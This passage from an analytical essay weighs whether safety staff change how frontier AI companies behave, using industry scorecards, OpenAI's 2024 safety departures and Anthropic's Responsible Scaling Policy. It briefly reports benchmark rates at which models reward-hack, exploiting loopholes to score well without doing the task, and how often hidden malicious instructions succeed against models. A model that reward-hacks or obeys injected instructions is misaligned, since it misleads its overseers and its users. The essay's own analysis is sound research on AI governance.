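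Early signatories scored higher than later ones, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, compared with non-members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten. The two groups overlap almost entirely, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored no better than Adobe, which signed later. One company is not conclusive evidence, but this suggests that signing early mattered less than being the kind of company that joins the Forum.

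Forum membership also earned points directly, since two of the indicators cover information sharing with other companies. Without those two, the gap between members and non-members shrinks from about 34 points to a little over 30, so the points earned for membership itself explain only a small part of the gap.

The individual indicators are more useful than the totals. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the commitment named, such as biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems. They were also the only two that had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. Safety-minded staff have long asked for these practices and few customers demand them, so they are the study's best evidence that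 engagement had an effect. But OpenAI and Anthropic also had some of the most capable models, which a government would most want to test.

Other indicators fit the reformist account less well. Only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they empower their trust and safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic failed this indicator, despite employing some of the best-known safety researchers. Security of model weights was poor at nearly every company. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in one place, where Palantir gets no marks, and 23 percent in another, where Palantir gets full marks.

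### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth in a series by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every domain, and each could decide how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

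| Company | Overall score | Grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three companies with the deepest roots in the safety community again ranked highest, by a wider margin than in the White House study. Part of that margin is circular, because the existential safety domain gives credit for publishing safety research and supporting outside researchers, which is the job of safety staff. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, which outscored the rest in this domain only because of their research records and support for outside researchers.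 A company with many safety researchers will do well on an index that counts safety research, whether or not those researchers change how it builds and releases its models.

Two of the other indicators record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. The second is a poor measure of what insiders achieve, since no insider was likely to get a frontier company to sign, though an abolitionist may think it a fair test.

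### Founders, staff and safeguards

A founder who worries about AI risk will probably both hire safety staff and adopt safeguards. Companies with more safety staff would then tend to have more safeguards, even if the staff had no effect. The founder's worry is a confounder, a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Causation can also run the other way, because people who worry about AI would rather work for a company that already takes the problem seriously.

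Founders are only one such factor. In the White House study, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 80 percent and the other 13 companies about 47 percent, a gap of 33 points. But many of the 13 mainly sell software or chips, and some barely train models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights was barely relevant to them. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are a fairer comparison because they are closer to the leading three in wealth, technical ability and public scrutiny. They averaged 69 percent, which reduces the gap to 11 points. The two groups also have close ties, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner and Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic.

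A company with a worried founder and few safety staff would help separate the influence of founders from that of staff, and xAI comes close. Its founder, Elon Musk, helped start OpenAI and has warned about AI for more than a decade. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and xAI's score was half of Meta's. A founder's worry therefore does not seem to be enough, which supports the reformist case a little. The comparison is weakened by xAI's late start, which meant it had to catch up quickly. Also, a founder who hires almost nobody to work on safety may not be worried in the way that matters.

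There is also no reliable measure of safety involvement. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people who work on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together, which would make OpenAI the most involved of the four by headcount, though Anthropic gets better grades. Mentat also complains that the count doesn't clearly define safety work. The institute asked companies in its survey for the size of their safety teams, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

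### Rivals copy one another

AI companies read each other's policies, hire each other's staff and sit on the same industry bodies, so engagement at one company can change what the others do. Companies with less safety involvement therefore may not show what would have happened without it. Five of the nine companies in the index now have a published frontier safety framework, including Meta and xAI. If Meta wrote its framework partly because Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs, then the framework is partly an effect of engagement, and using Meta as the baseline hides that effect.

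Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company would score 50 without engagement. Engagement raises one company to 70, and its rivals copy half the improvement and reach 60. The comparison shows a gap of 10 points, although engagement raised the first company's score by 20 and each rival's by 10. Copying therefore makes engagement look less useful than it is, while worried founders make it look more useful. Nobody knows the size of either error, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

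OpenAI recently appeared to copy Anthropic. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that after Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI announced that it would allow at least some form of the same thing. A scorecard that gave both companies a point for this would show no difference between them, even if Anthropic's insiders had caused both decisions.

Companies can also copy each other's retreats from safety commitments. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities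 grow* (2026) says the findings suggest that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

If the expert is right, a comparison between the four companies would miss the harm, because they all moved together. But competition could also have pushed all four in the same direction without any of them copying another. Scores alone can't distinguish these two explanations, but the order of events would help, as would internal documents that mention a rival's change as a reason.

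Copying also prevents a comparison of companies from showing what the industry would look like if the safety community had stayed out of all of them, because every company in the sample has had years of exposure to the community's ideas. The comparison may still show roughly what Anthropic would be like with fewer safety staff, in a world where the community still exists and influences everyone else.

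### Scores and conduct

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. In the White House study, a zero could mean that a company had broken its promise or had kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a constructive step even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of sexual exploitation.

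This matters for engagement because safety staff write many of the documents that earn the points. If two companies test their models equally well, but only one has a safety team that publishes a long report on the tests, the other will score lower. An analyst who treats the score as a measure of conduct will then credit the safety team with better testing, when it only published a report. The report has some value because it lets outsiders check the tests, but publishing it is a different achievement from improving them.

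The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to take official reports as truthful. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but skipped it for the one in which it dropped from fourth place to seventh, so some of the drop may reflect the missing answers. Disclosure can also count against a company, since one that says nothing about its internal use gives the experts less to criticize. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely inside the company, and the experts counted this as a weakness.

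Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a scorecard from the startup Gray Swan with 17 benchmarks of how models behave when they act on their own. One measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and two of Anthropic's models did so in 4.1 percent, and the two companies' models took the top seven places. The rate was 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

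Google did best on another benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in text that the model reads. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. DeepMind, despite its long history of safety work, thus had the best result on one test and the worst of those compared here on another. Some of the contrast may come from differences between the products, since Flash is a smaller and cheaper line than Argon. Customers also dislike both failures, so commercial interest alone would push every company to fix them. Low rates of cheating at OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence about what safety staff add.

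### One chance in twenty

Even with a perfect measure, there would be very few companies to compare. Of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be counted as the high-involvement group, and these three took the top three places in the White House study. There are (6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, and only one of them picks the top three. If involvement made no difference and every way of assigning the high-involvement label were equally likely, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of getting this result.

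With six companies split three and three, the strongest possible result is that all three companies with more safety involvement rank above the other three. This would happen by chance one time in 20, which researchers in many fields treat as the weakest result worth reporting.

The result is also fragile. The 12 indicators on red-teaming, information sharing, weight security and outside reporting of flaws are closer to catastrophic risk than those on watermarks and job training. If we count only those 12, OpenAI and Anthropic satisfy 11 each, Microsoft 8, Google 7, and Amazon and Meta 6 each. OpenAI and Anthropic pull further ahead, but Microsoft overtakes Google, so two of the 20 assignments would now do at least this well. A reasonable choice about what to count has changed the odds from one in 20 to one in 10. An analyst who tried several such choices and reported only the best result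 would mislead readers and perhaps herself.

The AI Safety Index largely repeats the same evidence. It covers the same companies and many of the same practices, and its graders knew whose practices they were grading. The same three companies again came first out of nine, which would have a probability of 1 in 84 under a random ranking, but for these reasons the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

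These odds also depend on the label falling on companies at random, but founders, investors and job applicants decide where safety staff end up. A larger sample would make luck a less likely explanation but would not reduce confounding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has a similar limit in its comparison of six arrangements for governing AI. The arrangements that dealt with the most capable systems were under the most strain, but they also tended to have the weakest institutional design, and the sample could not separate the two explanations. Rost concluded that six cases support "pattern identification, not causal inference", and a comparison of the Forum members can support about as much.

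### OpenAI before and after the 2024 departures

Following a company over time removes some of the differences between companies. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at the company of interest and subtracts the change at a comparison company:

Effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A scores 70 for its safety practices before many of its safety staff leave and 72 afterward, while company B goes from 60 to 70. A improved by 8 points less than B, so the estimated effect of the departures is −8. If A's founders were always more worried about safety than B's, that doesn't affect the estimate, because it raised A's score equally before and after. The method assumes that A would have gained the same 10 points as B if its safety staff had stayed.

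OpenAI in 2024 looks like a natural case for this comparison because many of its safety staff had left. In July 2023 the company had set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder. By then about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to an October report in Fortune (2024).

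Much of OpenAI's neglect of safety came before the departures, which makes the case harder to use as evidence than it looks. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to this much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Staff reportedly had nine days to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the same week Sutskever and Leike resigned. When Leike left, he said that safety had for years "taken a back seat to shiny products". People seem to have left because safety had already become less of a priority, so a before-and-after comparison that blames the decline on their departures partly reverses cause and effect.

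One of Fortune's sources said, according to Quartz, that OpenAI never made clear whether its pledge meant 20 percent each year or 5 percent a year for four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. On the less generous reading, the team was due 5 units a year, which would be 5 percent of the total at first and 2.5 percent once the total had doubled. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent. That falls short on either reading, unless OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the last years, by which time the team no longer existed.

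In this case, insiders changed OpenAI's policy much more than its conduct. Abolitionists can fairly point out that some of the industry's most senior insiders won a public promise and could not get the company to keep it. Reformists can reply that the outcome should be compared with what would have happened without Sutskever and Leike, not with the promised 20 percent. OpenAI might have had no such team without them, and even 1 percent of its computing power would be a lot for most academic laboratories.

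It is hard to tell how OpenAI's safety practices changed afterward. OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies in the White House study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024, several months after half its safety staff had left. The departures may have made little difference to the practices the study measured, but it is at least as likely that the score was slow to reflect them, since a document published in 2023 still earned its point after its author had left. The study scored each company only once, so there is no earlier score to compare. In the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, OpenAI fell from C+ to C while Anthropic stayed at C+, but both editions came out more than a year after the departures, and one passage of the newer edition still gives OpenAI a C+.

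Anthropic, the obvious comparison company, also changed, because Leike and Schulman went there. In the invented example, suppose that 4 of company B's 10 points came from people it had hired from A. Without them B would have gained only 6 points, so A lost 4 points from the departures, not 8. The total effect of engagement across the two companies is then the same as before, with 4 points moved from A to B. Someone deciding whether to leave OpenAI for Anthropic should care about that total effect, but a difference-in-differences estimate would show a loss of 8 points.

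Other events at OpenAI around the same time could have changed its safety practices, for better or worse, even if nobody on the safety teams had resigned. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and most of its members were then replaced. ChatGPT had turned OpenAI from a research laboratory into a large consumer business competing with Google. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had often settled arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, left in September 2024. OpenAI also agreed that year to let the US government test its models, and new legal duties that would not apply equally to every company were coming. Agreements that kept some former employees from criticizing the company make it harder to learn which of these events affected its safety practices.

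OpenAI has also rebuilt its safety staff. Olson's count from early 2026 was about 200 people, and in the institute's survey the company listed teams working on interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), oversight and dangerous-capability tests. The departures look more like an interruption than a permanent loss, at least by headcount. OpenAI lost perhaps a year or two of work if the newcomers are as stubborn about awkward findings as the people they replaced. If they mostly meet the targets that managers set, the loss was a good deal larger, though neither scorecard would show the difference.

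## Tracing one decision inside a company

Comparing companies cannot separate the influence of safety staff from that of the founders who hired them, so an analyst also needs to look inside a single company. Political scientists do this by process tracing. They take one decision, list the rival explanations, work out what evidence there should be if each were true (plans, budgets, dates, arguments), and then look for it. Anthropic's RSP is a good subject because Karnofsky, who helped design it, has published a long account of what it changed at the company and where it went wrong.

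### Four tests for a claim

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the violent death of the racehorse trainer John Straker.

A straw-in-the-wind test makes a claim slightly more plausible if the claim passes and slightly less plausible if it fails. In the story, the stable's dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dog knew whoever took it.

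Failing a hoop test eliminates a claim, while passing only keeps it possible and slightly weakens rival claims. Fitzroy Simpson carried a stick that could have been the murder weapon, so he remains a suspect, but many innocent people also carry sticks.

A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Passing it confirms the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only somewhat. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", someone drugged the stable boy's supper with opium. The supper came from Straker's household, so the plot must have started there. Even without that clue, the household could still have been guilty.

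Passing a doubly decisive test confirms a claim and eliminates all the others, while failing it eliminates the claim. A single piece of evidence rarely provides such a test, so investigators combine weaker pieces. Sherlock Holmes, for example, rules out the human suspects and concludes that the horse kicked Straker.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and in a note added in 2019 he recommends newer methods that treat them as matters of degree. The table below uses invented probabilities to show how that works. Its last two columns give the number by which to multiply the odds that the claim, rather than its rival, is true.

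| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Evidence found | Evidence not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 2% | × 20 | × 0.61 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | × 48 | × 0.05 |

Three independent straws multiply the odds by about 3.4, far less than one smoking gun. They count for even less if all three come from the same person, because one mistake or motive could account for all of them. Collier also notes that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. A company can build a safeguard partly because of its policy and partly because it fears a lawsuit.

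### Where the RSP came from

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, the testing organization, to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies. Anthropic published the first one that September, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would need certain safeguards before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It included a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

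Karnofsky hoped that a company with a public standard would work hard to meet it, because falling short would be embarrassing. He also hoped that governments would find it easier to require what companies already did, and that testing would bring people closer to agreement about the risks. He says that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post on the idea suggested an escape clause for a careful developer whose rivals were rushing ahead. On this account, a policy could change a company's behavior without binding it, as long as its leaders disliked publicly missing their own targets.

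### From a public goal to working safeguards

Karnofsky's main claim is that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on a few especially dangerous subjects without something very much like the RSP. The protection comes from classifiers, separate models that scan users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the new kind they developed, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the RSP had created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

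Karnofsky gives more weight to what happened after the research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's production systems, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and update them as the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Anthropic's models on their own platforms ran the same checks. These jobs belonged to teams with different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. He thinks that without the policy, only some teams would have made the effort, and the protection would have been weak.

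The policy helped because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly declared the goal. A team that endangered it could expect objections and perhaps a complaint to senior management. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky reported to this officer and advised teams on what the ASL-3 standard required. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the standard. Afterward, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

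This could matter even if nobody at the company opposed the goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the whole system works only if six teams each do their part well, and that each has an 80 percent chance of doing so when left to its own priorities. If their chances are independent, all six succeed only 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). If a shared goal raises each team's chance to 95 percent, all six succeed 74 percent of the time, nearly three times as often.

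Karnofsky is less sure about information security. The RSP led Anthropic to hire and build more, which he thinks was good, but much of the effort went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the company's network at once, which makes it slow to copy a very large file. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the data limits.

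### The traces it should have left

Karnofsky's claim about jailbreaks has at least three alternative explanations. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, to avoid the scandal and lawsuits that would follow if its model helped someone make a weapon. Its safety-minded researchers might have built them without any policy, in which case engagement still deserves the credit but the RSP does not. Or Anthropic might have written its standards around safeguards it already intended to build.

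| Trace | Is it public? | What it does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A dated plan that ties the classifiers to the RSP | Yes, from October 2024 | Passes a hoop test |
| Classifiers aimed at the risks named in the policy | Yes | A fairly strong straw in the wind |
| Money and staff moved from other work | No | Unknown |
| A launch delayed until the classifiers were ready | No example given | A possible smoking gun, not found |
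| An objection from product or sales staff that leaders overruled | Only in general terms | A possible smoking gun, not found |

The plan is the clearest public evidence. In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic described four layers of protection it was building to meet the deployment standard: access controls, real-time classifiers on questions and answers, more thorough review of conversations afterward, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. Karnofsky's claim would be much weaker without such a plan, because Anthropic could then have built the classifiers for other reasons and credited the policy later. But a company worried about lawsuits would have made plans too, so the plan does little to rule out the commercial explanation.

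The choice of target is better evidence against that explanation. Anthropic put its most robust classifiers on chemical and biological weapons, which few customers ask about. A company thinking mainly of its brand would probably have spread the effort over the many subjects that embarrass it more often. Karnofsky asks whether moderate protection on more subjects would have been better than strong protection on a few. Staff trying to meet the standard as written would likely have chosen this target, though executives afraid of one enormous scandal might have chosen it too.

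Missing traces are harder to interpret, because their absence is evidence only if we would have expected to find them. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British education charity, borrows the example of searching a pocket for coins. Finding none is strong evidence that there are none, because you would have felt them. Not finding Anthropic's internal budgets is no evidence, since the company would hardly publish them. But Anthropic would have gained some credit by announcing that it had delayed a launch for safety, and Karnofsky had reason to mention a delay because he was arguing that the policy had changed the company's behavior. Neither describes such a delay. That counts a little against the claim that the RSP imposed large costs in 2025, but hardly at all against the claim that it got busy teams to cooperate.

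Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows that staff tracked the rules closely. They reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Staff who regarded the policy as public relations probably wouldn't have recorded a three-day delay. The policy was influencing the company's conduct, but Anthropic also adjusted the policy to fit its practice by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

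The same thing happened with security, at a more important moment. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard covered. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. One would expect this change if the standards followed what the company could manage. Anthropic's public list of changes shows no similar loosening of the deployment standard between the October plan and activation, so the claim about jailbreaks is stronger than a similar claim about security would be.

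The public evidence therefore makes it more likely than not that the RSP improved resistance to jailbreaks, but it doesn't show by how much. If an internal message showed that a product manager had asked to launch without the classifiers and an executive had refused because of the RSP, that single message would be nearly conclusive evidence that the RSP had an effect.

### How far to trust the witness

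Karnofsky has reasons to think well of the RSP. He helped invent this kind of policy, he works for Anthropic, and he led the writing of the latest version. One reader of his account pointed out that he also stands to gain, through his wife, when Anthropic goes public.

Karnofsky also reports failures, but most of them are reasons to adopt the new version, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. His success story supports the new version too, since it shows that the tool is worth keeping. His criticism of the old policy therefore doesn't make his account more believable the way an admission against interest normally would.

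Two of his statements do go against his own interests. His doubt about whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort weakens his best example. He also says there was enormous pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the most dangerous capabilities. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable judgments, but the admission gives critics a reason to doubt its past assessments, and someone who was only protecting Anthropic would have left it out.

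What he could observe also matters. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the RSP and joined full-time in January 2025, so he watched the classifiers go into use and took part in many of the decisions. He is a good source on what teams asked and who attended meetings, but a weaker one on why researchers chose their projects, since he is reporting other people's motives. He can only guess what Anthropic would have done without the policy, though he knows the company better than outsiders do.

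Other insiders described the same policy differently. One critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky says he never saw the policy this way, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression. The employees may have been sincere, but they were predicting how their employer would behave under pressure it had not yet faced, and insiders are much less reliable about that than about what happened in recent meetings.

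The most useful additional testimony would come from people with the opposite incentives, such as a sales manager who lost an argument over the classifiers or a former researcher who thinks the policy was a waste of time. If they agreed with Karnofsky about how the classifiers came into use, his motives would matter much less.

### OpenAI's safeguards in 2025

OpenAI introduced similar protections two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its users, and as a precaution treated it as highly capable in biology. That triggered safeguards against biological misuse under OpenAI's own framework. This appears to weaken Karnofsky's claim, because OpenAI did not have the RSP.

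But within a few months of the RSP, OpenAI adopted a very similar framework. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI to do so. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, and OpenAI followed soon enough that it may already have been working on a framework. Either way, both companies drew on the same ideas about linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, so OpenAI's behavior doesn't show what a company would do without those ideas.

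Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can help answer a narrower question, which is what would have happened if Anthropic alone had lacked an RSP. Its executives would have seen OpenAI install protections against biological misuse in the summer of 2025, and some would have wanted to match them. Anthropic's policy might then deserve credit for a head start of a few months, plus any extra resistance to jailbreaks that its classifiers provided. Measuring that extra resistance would require the same attackers to try both companies' systems over the same period.

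The timing also fits the commercial explanation. Both companies' models became more useful to would-be weapon makers at about the same time, so their lawyers would have started worrying then too, whatever their policies. A much better test would be a company with equally capable models, the same exposure to lawsuits and no serious framework. If it built equally strong classifiers, Karnofsky's claim would fail a hoop test.

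### Wrong incentives at the next level

Anthropic had deliberately left its higher safety levels vague. The company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It reached ASL-3 that same month, and in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

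People at the company generally understood that these levels would require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would amount to a pause. RAND, a research organization, judges that no company can currently meet the security standard it designed to stop the most capable attackers.

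Karnofsky says that the urgency of the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Teams could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. The policy also gave the company a reason to misjudge its own models. Its evaluators knew that if they found a model had crossed the policy's threshold, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, which would do the company great harm and, he thought, bring the public little benefit.

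These incentives were already becoming relevant. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning the model could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the threshold.

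A cynic would say Anthropic dropped the rule because it was about to apply. Karnofsky says he and his colleagues were correcting design flaws. The dates fit both explanations. He had been pushing for the change for a year, so it can't have been a sudden reaction to one model, but he also thought the time left to change the policy might run out fairly soon. The rule was flawed because nobody could meet its requirement, and fixing that became urgent as the models got closer to the point where the rule would apply.

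### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains no such commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which includes security against theft by states. The company also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not regard as binding.

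Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, especially in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests there, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models existed by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the requirements at higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic says it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

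Executives were blunter with *TIME*. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

GovAI shows that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first version had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards and urge the US government to regulate if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match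 them, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

GovAI's analysts disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, or dropped the commitment and explained why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have attracted more attention than admitting to those risks in a published report. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. *A Matter of Trust*, the first part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes the loss more seriously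 and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The second part calls the new policy a plan of action that the company can change whenever it likes.

Chan (2026), who helped write the original post on the idea, is more pessimistic in *Have we already lost?* and now thinks that voluntary commitments by single companies are unlikely to hold. In Chan's view, OpenAI and DeepMind had the next-best policies but were much less strict about when they could keep a model in use. Many other companies' policies contain nothing about withdrawing a model, and xAI has plausibly already broken its own policy. In 2024, Chan and others had planned on commitments like these as the leading way to gain time before AI became too powerful to control.

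Karnofsky and Chan differ mostly about what the policies were for. Chan wanted them to delay dangerous development, which they have not done. Karnofsky wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, and he can point to one company that did. A reader who accepts every fact in both accounts could conclude that the RSP failed to delay dangerous development but partly succeeded as a management tool.

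### Cheap measures and costly ones

Anthropic built the classifiers, which it says it could do at reasonable cost. It dropped the commitment to pause, and pausing might have made it lose its position in the industry. These decisions may suggest, but don't establish, that insiders can get a company to adopt safeguards that require little sacrifice but not ones that require a lot.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Some of what Anthropic gave up was impossible at any price. No company could have met RAND's highest standard in 2026, so we can infer little from that failure about how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. A pause is a fairer test, since any company can stop training models. But the old policy never required one, because Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed the relevant threshold without the required safeguards. We have seen the company withdraw a promise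 to pause, but we have not seen safety staff ask for a pause and be overruled.

The person who led the change also came from the safety community. Karnofsky believes that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. If he is right, the company did what a well-informed safety advocate would want, and the episode is little evidence of whether such people can win an argument against the company's interests. Abolitionists reasonably reply that people who spend years inside a company may come to be persuaded by arguments that serve its interests. On that view, engagement influenced the insiders more than the company. Karnofsky was already defending escape clauses in 2023, before he joined, which is some evidence against this. The employees who had described the policy as a mast are better evidence for the abolitionists' view, if they now support the new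 version.

The record puts rough limits on how much disruption the RSP could get Anthropic to accept. The policy was enough to make many teams put up with slower work and annoyed customers, but not enough to keep the company committed to a unilateral stop that might last years. The range between those limits is very wide and includes a delay of two or three months to a single model, which many reformists would regard as a real achievement.

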